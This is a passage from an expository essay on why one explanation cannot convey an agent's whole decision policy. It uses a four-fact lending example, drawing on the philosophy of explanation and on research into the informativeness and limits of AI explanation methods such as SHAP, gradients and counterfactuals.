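# Why one explanation cannot describe an agent's whole decision policy, and how to judge partial explanations

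## A decision, the policy behind it, and what an answer to "why?" conveys

An explanation of a decision answers a "why" question, such as why a bank approved a loan, why a doctor chose one drug over another, or why a chess program gave up its queen. Philosophers have asked since antiquity what such answers consist of. Researchers in artificial intelligence began asking too once programs made decisions that people wanted to understand.

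An agent is whatever makes the decision, whether a person, a program or an AI model. Its *decision policy* is the mapping from every situation it could face, including those that never arise, to what it would do there. An *act of explaining* is a single utterance, made to a particular listener, that answers a "why" question, usually about one case. Even when the utterance is true and the policy is short, working out how much the utterance can tell the listener about the policy is harder than it looks.

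### A lending agent that looks at four facts

Take a made-up agent that decides on loan applications. It looks at four yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a steady income, has existing debt, has defaulted on a past loan, and has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot). It approves an application if

(income and no past default) or (guarantor and no existing debt)

and refuses it otherwise.

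Four yes/no facts make 2⁴ = 16 possible cases, and the agent approves seven of them. Four of the approved cases have an income and no past default, whatever the debt and guarantor facts are. Four have a guarantor and no debt, whatever the income and past default facts are. One case satisfies both halves of the rule, so the total is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. The one-line rule and a list of all sixteen outcomes describe the same policy.

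One applicant has a steady income, no debt, no past default and no guarantor. The agent approves her and prints the line "because you have a steady income". The line is true. If she had no steady income and nothing else changed, the agent would refuse her. Her income is therefore a *but-for cause*, a fact without which the decision would have been different, all else unchanged. Having no past default is also a but-for cause, but the line omits it. The table compares her with the four possible applicants who differ from her in exactly one fact.

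| Case | Income | Debt | Past default | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | yes | no | no | no | approve |
| Same, but no income | no | no | no | no | refuse |
| Same, but with debt | yes | yes | no | no | approve |
| Same, but with a past default | yes | no | yes | no | refuse |
| Same, but with a guarantor | yes | no | no | yes | approve |

### Local and global explanation

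People who build explanation methods sort them by how much of the policy they cover. A *local explanation* explains one decision, and a *global explanation* describes how the agent decides across all cases. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, divides the methods in its field into these two groups.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) makes the distinction between global and local explanations exact. Let f be the function that the agent computes, and let X_rel be the region of inputs on which people mean to use it. A global explanation is a simple model that approximates f well on X_rel. A local explanation of the case x\* is a simple model that approximates f well on the ball B_r(x\*) = {x : d(x, x\*) ≤ r}, where d measures the distance between cases and r is the ball's radius. It need not approximate f well outside the ball.

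For the lending agent, we can measure the distance between two applicants as the number of facts on which they differ. The ball of radius 1 around the applicant then contains exactly the five cases in the table. The model "approve if income and no past default" gets all five right. Over all sixteen cases it gets three wrong, all of them applicants whom the agent approves only because they have a guarantor and no debt. So the same model can be a perfect local explanation but a faulty global one.

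The line that the applicant received conveys less than a model would. It names one fact but doesn't tell her in which other cases that fact would lead to the same decision. It is a *partial explanation* because it gives some, but not all, of what the decision depended on. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a similar loan example, in which income explains one applicant's result well because other applicants with that income will probably get the same decision whatever their age. Yet income may have low relevance across the whole population if outcomes depend on how the features interact. The lending agent's decisions involve such an interaction, since income makes no difference for an applicant with a past default.

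One reason to explain single decisions is that a whole policy can be too large to describe. Sixteen cases fit on a page, but thirty yes/no facts would make more than a billion. *STACHE* (2025) gives another reason. An agent that generally performs well can still make a sudden, catastrophic error, such as steering a taxi into a wall, and then people need the cause of that one action. The paper's method examines how stable the decision is and what would change it. The table shows both for the applicant, who would still be approved if she had debt or a guarantor, but not if she lost her income or had a past default.

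### Explanation as information about causes

A one-line answer to "why?" can explain a decision without conveying the policy behind it. In "Causal Explanation" (*Philosophical Papers Volume II*, 1986), David Lewis argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." Much later work starts from this view.

Lewis's example of a causal history is a car crash. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause it. Without any one of them, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each cause has causes of its own. The driver's recklessness has roots in his childhood, and it leads both to the drinking and to the bald tyre. There are also further events between these causes and the crash. The corner and the oncoming car cause a swerve, which with the tyre and the ice causes a skid, and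 the drunk driver then brakes and makes matters worse. Lewis holds that a causal history is at least enormous and may be infinite.

People who argue about "the cause" of the crash can agree on its history. One names the tyre, another the drink, and another the driver's upbringing. All three are part of that history, and people disagree only about which part matters most for the inquiry at hand. Similarly, a bank clerk who attributes the loan to the applicant's clean record does not contradict the printed line.

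Lewis also distinguishes two senses of "explanation". An act of explaining is an event in which someone who has information about a causal history tries to convey it to someone else. We can ask who performed the act, when, and in what words. A chunk of explanatory information is a proposition about the causal history, which can be known or complicated, and can be true even if nobody has ever uttered it. The strongest true proposition about an event's history contains all the others. Lewis calls it the *whole explanation* and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey that much.

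The lending agent's rule is short, but it is still different from the whole explanation of this approval. The whole explanation would also include how the applicant found her job, what made her apply, who wrote the rule and why, and so on backwards, with the rule entering only at the last step. This history covers how one approval came about, while the policy determines what the agent would do even with people who never apply. The two overlap. Lewis counts standing states, such as the presence of copper in a sample, as events in a broad sense, so the presence of the rule in the agent's memory is plausibly among the causes of the approval. Someone who received the whole explanation would therefore receive the rule too. But real listeners receive only part of the explanation, and that part can be true and useful without including the rule.

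Even a small part of an explanation conveys some information. An explainer can name a cause, trace a chain of causes, say only that the history contains some event of a certain kind, or report what the history does not contain, such as a plot behind a suspicious meeting that was really a coincidence. Lewis finds some information even in the stock example of an empty explanation, the doctor's statement that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". That at least rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and that merchants secretly give a real sleeping drug to everyone who takes it. His test is whether a statement excludes some hypotheses about how the event came about. "Because you have a steady income" passes easily, since it excludes an agent that approves everybody, one that draws lots, and one that looks only at past defaults, though it does not exclude the many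 other rules that would have approved the applicant and are consistent with the same answer.

### Does a proper explanation have to state the rule?

An older theory, the *covering-law model*, requires more of an explanation. The philosopher Carl Hempel developed it from the 1940s on. It defines an explanation as a valid argument from general laws and particular facts to the event, so every proper explanation includes a general rule. In the loan example, the argument would be that the agent approves everyone with an income and no past default, that the applicant has an income and no past default, and that the agent therefore approves her.

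But people often explain things without stating any laws. The philosopher Michael Scriven's example was that a knee hitting a desk caused an inkwell to tip over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects such impacts with such spills. This concedes that an explanation can leave its law unstated. Likewise, a speaker can imply that some rule links income to approval without saying which rule, and a listener can believe the explanation without knowing the rule.

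Hempel compared such an incomplete statement to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that explanation is more like treasure that a shipwreck has scattered over the sea floor. Nobody will ever find all of it, but each coin is worth having and gives a clue to where others may lie. On his view, people can have more or less of an explanation, and no particular amount is standard.

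Lewis's view seems better than Hempel's, at least for an agent's decisions. The covering-law argument for the loan is valid and its premises are true, but it leaves out the half of the rule about guarantors. Even a textbook explanation of one decision, then, need not contain the whole policy. Hempel's model does show that a cited fact explains through some general connection, which a one-line answer leaves unstated.

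### How acts of explaining fail

If explaining is a way of giving information, it can go wrong in the same ways, of which Lewis lists seven. The information may be false, as "because you have a guarantor" would be. It may be true but too little, like "because of something on your form". Under the same heading, Lewis includes information that leaves open possibilities too unlike one another. Oddly, the lending agent's explanation would have this fault if the printed line gave the entire rule: you have an income and no past default, or you have a guarantor and no debt. That describes the policy completely, but a colleague who has not seen the application could not tell from it which of two quite different routes led to this approval.

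The answer may also be stale news, as it would be for an applicant who knew all along that her income had decided the matter. The explainer may be right by luck, like a clerk who guesses at the reason without looking it up. He may address a question the listener did not have, or bury the answer in forty pages of printout. Finally, he may leave standing a mistake that she brought with her, for instance the belief that her freedom from debt helped. (It did not. Debt makes no difference to an applicant without a guarantor.)

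Lewis insists that nothing on the list is unique to explanation. Someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network can fail in the same ways. But the list mixes faults in the information with faults in how well it suits the listener, whose needs depend heavily on what she is asking.

### Why this rather than that?

The same "why" sentence can express several different questions. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) uses the example of why Adam ate the apple. This could mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back, but a poor one if the alternative was a pear. Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question always comes with a *contrast class*,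 a set of alternatives that speakers usually leave unspoken, and that an answer has to favour what happened over the rest of the set. A single alternative is a *contrast case*. Much of the literature calls it the "foil", and calls what actually happened the "fact".

The comparison in a "why?" question can determine whether it has an answer. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do. A mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Someone at his country club, where every member has had untreated syphilis, asks why he, of all the members, has paresis. This question has no answer, although it concerns the same man and the same illness.

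The same is true of the loan. The applicant has a neighbour with a steady income, no debt and no guarantor, who once defaulted on a loan. The agent refuses him. If she asks why the agent approved her rather than him, the printed line about her steady income doesn't answer the question, because he has one too. The right answer is her clean record. If she asks instead why the agent approved her rather than someone with a clean record and no income, the right answer is her income, and her clean record explains nothing.

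Lewis held that the answer to a contrastive question ("why this rather than that?") should give information about the history of what happened that would not also have applied to the history of the alternative. His example is his 1979 trip to Melbourne, when he might have gone to Oxford instead. He chose Melbourne because Monash University invited him. He also went because he liked places with good friends and good philosophy, but that would equally have brought him to Oxford, so it does not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford.

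Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, showed that Lewis's test accepts causes that don't explain the difference between two cases. Suppose that Smith and Jones both have syphilis and only Smith develops paresis. Smith's syphilis passes the test because it caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, but it cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. The applicant and her neighbour are a similar pair. Her income helped cause her approval but would not have helped cause his, because his own income would have counted instead. By Lewis's test, "because you have a steady income" would explain the difference between their outcomes, even though both have a steady income.

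Lipton's repair is to look for an actual difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's history. Both people have an income, but only she has a clean record, so her record is the difference. Lipton admits that this repair is too simple, and one problem he leaves open is what to cite when fact and foil differ in several ways. For example, someone with no income, no clean record and no guarantor differs from the applicant in two facts. The lending agent would still refuse him if he had just an income or just a clean record, so only the two together make the difference.

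Lipton thinks the applicant asks about a neighbour because he stands in for the applicant herself as she might have been. She wants to know how things would have been different if the agent had refused her, but that question has no definite answer, since she might have lost her job or might have defaulted. The comparison with the neighbour settles it by holding fixed whatever the two people share, including things she does not know they share. This makes contrastive answers easy to give. "You have never defaulted" completely answers the question about the neighbour, and neither the speaker nor the listener needs to know that the agent has a rule about guarantors. For the same reason, the answer leaves out most of the policy.

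Some contrastive questions have no answer. If the agent drew lots among applicants, one could describe how a winner came to be approved, from her application to the draw, but nothing before the result would distinguish her case from a loser's. Lewis concludes that people can explain a chance event, but not why it turned out one way rather than another.

### How much depends on the questioner

Van Fraassen draws a more radical conclusion from contrast than Lewis does. For Lewis, the whole explanation exists even if nobody can tell it. Van Fraassen holds that an explanation exists only relative to a question. In his view, an omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer every why-question, but that information would not yet be an explanation. He borrows the example of a death on the road, which a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence,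 a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. The planner holds the brakes fixed and varies the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder does the reverse, and nobody can do both at once.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if context may decide what counts as relevant, then anything can explain anything, and the position of the stars can explain the hour of a person's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies on van Fraassen's behalf that accepted science restricts what may count as relevant, but it finds the resulting theory rather deflationary. It also points out that all sides can accept that people's interests determine which question they ask. They disagree about whether interests still matter once the question is fully specified.

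A person's interests determine which comparison they ask about, and so which part of the agent's policy the answer reveals. If the agent follows a known rule, those interests do not seem to affect the answer once the comparison is chosen. When someone asks why the agent approved the applicant rather than her neighbour, the two files and the rule determine the answer.

### From philosophy to AI research

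These ideas reached AI research largely through one review, Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that people who build explainable systems mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that those who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He opens his philosophical chapter with Lewis's thesis and takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from Lipton. He covers only what he calls everyday, or local, explanations of why particular things happened.

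Miller's main findings are that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that explainers select one or two causes out of many. In one well-known experiment, a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people name only a handful. They tend to pick abnormal causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they mention the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, since oxygen is present at every launch. Similarly, a lender whose customers nearly all have clean records would tend to mention the income. Miller also found that causes satisfy people more than statistics do, and that explainers fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

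Miller may overstate his case when he writes that people do not ask why an event happened, but why it happened instead of some other event. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, two philosophers he cites, hold that people sometimes simply want to know how something came about, often out of curiosity. They accept that other questions contrast two properties of one thing (why did the agent approve her rather than refuse her?), two things (why her and not the neighbour?) or two times (why this year and not last?). Even then, the questioner often leaves the contrast unspoken, so a system that receives a bare "why?" has to guess it.

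The review has had a lasting influence. Miller turned the philosophical accounts into formal definitions in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), using structural causal models, which are sets of variables linked by equations. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) bases its philosophical part on his review and lets the person who receives an explanation decide whether it suffices.

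*D'BEAST* (2026) answers a contrastive question about a driving agent: why did it choose action A rather than action B? The foil, B, comes from an altered agent, for which the researchers removed the bad experiences from the training log or neutralised their penalties. This altered agent fails where the full agent reaches its goal. The method picks a late decision at which the two agents would act differently, then searches for the smallest group of bad experiences without which the full agent would no longer prefer A. The explanation may point to a particular training episode in which the car left the road, which is information about causal history in Lewis's sense. A separate, global test compares how often the full and altered agents reach the goal.

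### What an answer reveals and what it is for

The philosopher Peter Achinstein, who studied acts of explaining, distinguished correct explanations from good ones. A correct explanation gives a true answer, but it may still be bad for an audience whose interests or abilities it doesn't suit. When an agent has a policy, we should also distinguish how much of the policy an answer reveals from whether the answer is adequate for the asker's purpose.

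Suppose the agent had instead told the applicant, "We approve anyone who has a guarantor and no debt." This is true and determines the outcome in four of the sixteen cases, but it has nothing to do with her approval, because she has no guarantor. "Unlike your neighbour, you have never defaulted" determines the outcome only for the two of them, but it answers her question. It would not help an inspector who has to find out whether people with a past default can ever get a loan from this lender. The inspector would learn from the first explanation that they can, if they have a guarantor and no debt.

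## Why one answer leaves most of the policy open

The inspector who wants to know whether people with a past default can ever get a loan learns nothing about it from the applicant's printed line. The line is true and the agent's rule is short, so the trouble lies elsewhere. An argument with three premises explains it, and it applies to any agent:

1. A policy fixes what the agent does in every case it could face.
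2. A true answer to one "why" question fixes what the agent does in only some of those cases.
3. Many possible policies agree on those cases and differ on the rest.

So someone who has only the answer cannot tell which of these policies the agent follows. The first premise is true by definition. The second has exceptions, because a sentence can state a whole rule. The third depends on which policies are possible to begin with.

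### Counting the policies that remain

The lending agent can face 16 cases and either approves or refuses in each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible policies. An applicant who learns only that the agent approved her knows its decision in one case. Half of the policies make that decision, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 are still possible.

If we also know that her income was a but-for cause, a second case is settled, because the policy must refuse someone like her but without an income. This halves the number of possible policies again, to 16,384. The remaining policies differ widely. One approves everybody who has ever defaulted, another refuses everybody with a guarantor, and a third approves only people exactly like the applicant.

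The agent could have given a fuller answer: "A steady income and a clean record are enough for approval, and you needed both." The first half fixes four cases, since any applicant with both gets the loan regardless of debts or a guarantor. The second half fixes two more, since this applicant would have been refused without the income or with a past default. With six cases fixed, ten remain open, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies are still possible.

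The fuller answer leaves ten of the sixteen cases open, and the 1,024 remaining policies include every possible combination of decisions on those ten. It still excludes more than 98 per cent of the policies, because each case that an answer settles halves the number remaining. For someone who wants to predict the agent, the open cases are a better guide than this percentage. If she considers all 65,536 policies equally likely before reading it, the fuller answer leaves her with even odds on each of the ten. Any firmer expectation about those cases comes from her own assumptions about the agent.

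An answer leaves more policies open when the agent considers more facts. With n yes/no facts there are 2ⁿ cases and 2^(2ⁿ) policies, and an answer that fixes k cases leaves 2^(2ⁿ − k) policies possible. With thirty facts, the approval and the but-for cause together still fix only two cases, out of more than a billion. The fuller answer fixes about 268 million cases, a quarter of the total, because the word "enough" applies to everyone with an income and a clean record, but it leaves about 805 million open. So answers of about the same length can differ enormously in their *coverage*, the share of cases that fit the stated reason.

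### What the listener already assumes

Real listeners rule out some policies from the start because they know something about banks, or about the kind of program that makes the decision. Much of what they conclude about the policy can come from this background knowledge.

Suppose the listener knows that the rule is a plain list of required facts, such as "steady income, no past default". For each of the four facts, the list can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. If she hears the fuller answer, only one remains: approve people with an income and no past default, and refuse everyone else. She then knows from one sentence about one applicant what the agent does in all sixteen cases, so the third premise is false for her.

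The lending agent's real policy has a second route through a guarantor, so it is not a plain list. This listener would overlook that route and be certain that the agent refuses anyone with a past default. She would be wrong about people with a past default who have a guarantor and no debt. The answer was true and she reasoned correctly from it, but she had assumed before hearing it that the policy was a plain list.

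A more cautious listener might assume only that favourable facts never count against an applicant, so an income, a clean record, a guarantor or freedom from debt cannot turn an approval into a refusal. Of the 65,536 policies, 168 satisfy this condition, including the real one. The table shows how many policies each listener cannot rule out.

| What the listener learns | Any policy is possible | Favourable facts never hurt | The rule is a list of required facts |
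|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 65,536 | 168 | 81 |
| The agent approved the applicant | 32,768 | 148 | 16 |
| Her income was also a but-for cause | 16,384 | 64 | 8 |
| An income and a clean record suffice, and she needed both | 1,024 | 14 | 1 |

The cautious listener's fourteen policies agree on ten cases and disagree on six, all of which concern people who have a guarantor but lack an income or a clean record. She does not know whether a guarantor can make up for a past default, but she knows to ask about this. She can also make a reasonable guess, since eleven of the fourteen policies approve someone with a past default who has an income, a guarantor and no debt.

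Background knowledge is therefore a good reply to the counting argument when that knowledge is correct. But neither listener can tell from the fuller answer whether her assumption is right, because the answer is consistent with both assumptions.

### When an explanation is informative

Most AI models take numbers as inputs, such as an income in dollars, so there are too many policies to count. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets instead. It studies *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model.

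Let F be the class of functions that the listener considers possible. The agent computes one of them, f, and decides the case x₀. After the decision, the listener can narrow F down to

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)},

which contains every function that gives the same output in this case. After the explanation, she can narrow it further to

F_explain = {g in F_predict : the explanation she received is also correct for g at x₀}.

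For the listener who thinks any lending policy is possible, F_predict has 32,768 members. If the explanation is that income was a but-for cause, F_explain has 16,384.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation *non-trivial* if it excludes at least one function, but they show that this standard is too easy to meet. Take a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes/no tests to its inputs. Its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the result of a test changes. An explanation that gives the slope at x₀ will therefore give zero, which excludes only the trees that jump at exactly x₀.

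Their actual test uses a random sample S of n cases. Each function produces a list of n outputs on the sample. Write F_predict|S for all the lists that functions in F_predict can produce, and F_explain|S likewise. The explanation is *informative* for that n if

Pr( F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S ) > 0.

In other words, there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a previously possible pattern of decisions. A method is *fully uninformative* on a class if its explanations fail this test at every sample size, for every function in the class and almost every case.

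The test is lenient because an explanation passes if it limits the agent's behaviour in even one region with nonzero probability. An earlier version of the paper used a stricter test, based on how well the functions in each set can fit random labels. Every explanation that passes the stricter test also passes the current one, so failing the current test is more serious than failing the earlier one.

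The table gives the main results for four popular methods. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests it applies to any one case.

| Method | What the listener receives | Fully uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes as each input changes slightly | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions with a limited slope that changes only gradually; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
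| Counterfactual | An altered case that gets the other decision | Continuous functions; differentiable functions; trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| SHAP | A share of the output for each input, averaged over ways of fixing some inputs and varying the others | Trees of any depth, and sums of such trees with one input each | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A rule that the case fits, and the share (below 100 per cent) of fitting cases that get the same decision | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |

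The proof for gradients shows how an explanation can be exactly correct and still be uninformative. Let g be any differentiable function that agrees with f at x₀, and draw a random sample. With probability 1, no sampled case is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. Changing g inside the ball to match f near the centre, and joining the two parts smoothly, gives a function with f's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on the whole sample. This works for every g, so the gradient excludes no pattern of outputs. Limiting the slope does not prevent this, because a function can still have tiny, rapid wiggles. Gradients completely determine a linear function, but they are fully uninformative about functions that are only very close to linear.

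A similar construction works for deep trees. A SHAP explanation depends only on the function's average output and on cases that share at least one input value with x₀. A tree with no depth limit can therefore put each sampled case in a tiny box of its own and give it any output without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K boxes. Once the sample is large enough to use them all, the tree can no longer be adjusted this way, and the explanation begins to rule out some functions.

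These results extend the counting argument to inputs that can take any value in a range. In the lending example, a counterfactual settles one case out of sixteen, which is enough to pass the test. With continuous inputs, it settles a single point, which a random sample will almost surely not contain. Adding more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided their rules do not overlap).

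There are two ways to restore the information. One is to limit the class, as the right-hand column of the table does. But the listener has to know about the limit, because a shallow tree doesn't help her if she thinks it might be deep.

The other way is to give her a guarantee about a whole region. If a counterfactual is the *nearest* case with the other decision, then everything nearer gets the same decision as x₀, and the explanation is informative on trees of any depth. In practice, programs find counterfactuals by a rough search that does not guarantee they are the nearest. An anchor without exceptions, such as "A steady income and a clean record are enough", is also informative at any depth. Gradients become informative if they come with a radius around x₀ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it.

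Günther and colleagues count only what an explanation rules out with certainty, which seems to be the main weakness of their framework. A listener who thinks smooth functions are much more likely than wiggly ones could reasonably learn something from a gradient, even though it rules out no pattern of outputs. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future research, along with the question of how much information an explanation carries. Their theorems also cover only data in tables. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

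### Whether trained models are as unruly as the theorems allow

The class of all differentiable functions contains some very strange ones. If training rarely produces them, a theorem about the whole class may have little relevance to the models people use. There is good evidence that training favours simple functions.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that compute yes/no functions of yes/no inputs. A lending policy is a function of this kind. The number of such functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. The networks' bias towards simple functions exactly cancels this growth, but the bias depends on how engineers set up the network. In an extreme "chaotic" setting, according to the 2023 preprint of the same title, the bias disappears and every function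 is equally likely. Such a network would match the expectations of a listener who gives all 65,536 policies equal weight.

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, have a similar bias. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) measures it by *sensitivity*, the number of inputs that would each change the output if reversed alone. The applicant's case has a sensitivity of 2, because reversing the answer about either her income or her clean record would change the decision. The lending agent's sensitivity averages 1.5 over all sixteen cases, compared with an expected average of 2 for a policy chosen at random. A policy that approved only people with an even number of "yes" answers would score 4, because any single change would reverse the decision.

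Kövér and colleagues prove that on long inputs, a transformer with random starting values almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity cases. In their experiments, this bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training. Similarly, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of actual language models (GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa) depend on a small subset of their inputs.

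So a listener should not treat all policies as equally likely. If she knows that an agent is a trained network, she has some reason to expect it to treat similar cases alike. But this does not tell her which simple policy it has, and a preference for simplicity can mislead her. The simplest rule that fits the fuller answer about the loan is "approve people with an income and no past default", which differs from the agent's real rule in three cases.

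*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each input a score, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline case and the case in question. The paper proves that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, two models can receive the same score for an input yet respond to it in opposite ways near x₀. In this worst case, a user who relies on the score can do no better than guess how the model responds.

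They then tested whether this result holds for real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and sampled twenty test cases. By varying an input and running the model, they found whether increasing that input raised or lowered the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model near the case, could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

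The result also holds for simple functions. For one-input models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

Nagarajan and Li (2021) report a more encouraging result in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*. They note that the more complex a function is, the smaller the neighbourhood in which a simple local model can imitate it. If every neighbourhood is tiny, an explanation of one case is no use for the next. They measured how much neighbourhoods overlap for networks trained on several standard prediction tasks, using a factor that runs from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to √m, when none of the m training cases' neighbourhoods overlap. The factor grew only about as fast as m^0.2, so the local models could cover fairly wide neighbourhoods without large errors.

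Together, these studies suggest that the worst-case theorems are too pessimistic about some explanations of some trained models, mainly local explanations on tabular data. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients did badly on ordinary networks too. It seems unsafe to assume, without checking, that training has made a model simple enough for its explanations to be informative.

### Stating the whole rule in one sentence

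The second premise, that an answer fixes the decision in only some cases, has an exception. The agent could have told the applicant, "We approve people who have an income and no past default, or a guarantor and no debt, and nobody else." This answer takes a few seconds to say and rules out all but one of the 65,536 possible policies.

This is an exception, and it shows that the length of an answer doesn't limit how much of a policy it can convey. Without the words "and nobody else", the sentence would fix the seven approvals but leave the nine other cases open, so 2⁹ = 512 policies would remain. People who explain a decision rarely add such words, because a question about one approval gives them no reason to discuss refusals.

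Few policies can be stated briefly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so they can compute at most that many functions. By the same count, descriptions of up to ten bits in any fixed language can single out at most 2,047 of the 65,536 lending policies, about 3 per cent. With thirty facts, even book-length descriptions can single out only a vanishingly small share. The lending agent's policy is one of the exceptions because its designer wrote a short rule for it.

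If an agent's policy cannot be stated briefly, any much shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rao proves this for every explanation significantly simpler than the model it describes, and also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in its own region. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that if a simplified model is wrong in some rare region, a shift towards cases in that region can expose the error while the original model performs as well as before. For example, "Approve people with an income and no past default" would describe the lender almost perfectly while few applicants had guarantors, but would fail often if the bank began advertising guaranteed loans.

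Could a capable AI model happen to have a policy that is short enough to state? Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show that this depends on its task. They prove that, apart from small terms,

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task.

The prediction error here is the average logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If the task is complex and the model does it well, the explanation has to be long. Approving loans on four facts is simple enough for a short and complete rule, but general conversation is too complex for one. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations of models that do complex tasks well should cover only the behaviour that matters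 for the application, and that regulators should expect these explanations to be incomplete.

### Rule-following: a different problem about finite evidence

Philosophers know a similar-looking puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any action can be made to fit the rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke turned this into a famous argument in 1982. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

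x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, the right answer is 5.

As in the loan example, a finite number of cases fits many rules. But in the counting argument, the agent has a definite policy, and the question is how much of it a listener can know. Kripke's sceptic asks whether there is any fact about which rule the speaker was following. He allows her perfect memory. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that he also allows her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could bear on the matter. If she still can't point to something that makes plus the rule she was following, he concludes that nothing does. Most commentators therefore think the challenge is about what exists rather than what people can know, although the philosopher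 Hannah Ginsborg disagrees.

The two arguments also have different remedies. A listener can stop counting by reading the lending agent's code or by correctly assuming that its rule is a plain list. Kripke's sceptic accepts neither kind of reply. If the speaker says that she learned a general instruction for adding, he asks what the words of the instruction meant. Kripke also rejects the replies that she works like an adding machine and that plus is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help someone guess an agent's policy only if the agent has one.

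Kripke also requires that whatever fact makes her rule plus should show why she is justified in answering 125. A decision policy, as used here, covers only what the agent would do. If a bug made the lending agent refuse someone its designer meant it to approve, the refusal would be part of its policy. Sixteen trials would reveal the whole policy, but the sceptic could still ask which rule the agent had been following.

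## Reasons that count in one case and not in the next

A steady income often makes no difference to the lending agent's decision, though an applicant who reads "because you have a steady income" will probably expect it to help other people too. The sixteen possible cases form eight pairs in which the applicants differ only in whether they have an income. Income changes the decision in three of those pairs, and never for someone with a past default. The explanation the applicant read is still true. People also sincerely give reasons for one decision that don't count in the next, and moral philosophers have argued at length about how this can happen.

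### Holism about reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The opposing view, *atomism*, is that anything that is a reason in one case is a reason of the same kind in every case.

Dancy's best example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Now the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy insists that its looking red no longer supports "it is red" at all, rather than being outweighed by stronger evidence. Reasons for action can reverse too. The illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it,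 but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

Holists need words for the parts of a situation that affect a reason without being reasons themselves. The table lists the usual terms. Dancy's main term for a supporting reason is *favourer*.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts in favour of an act | She is in trouble and needs help |
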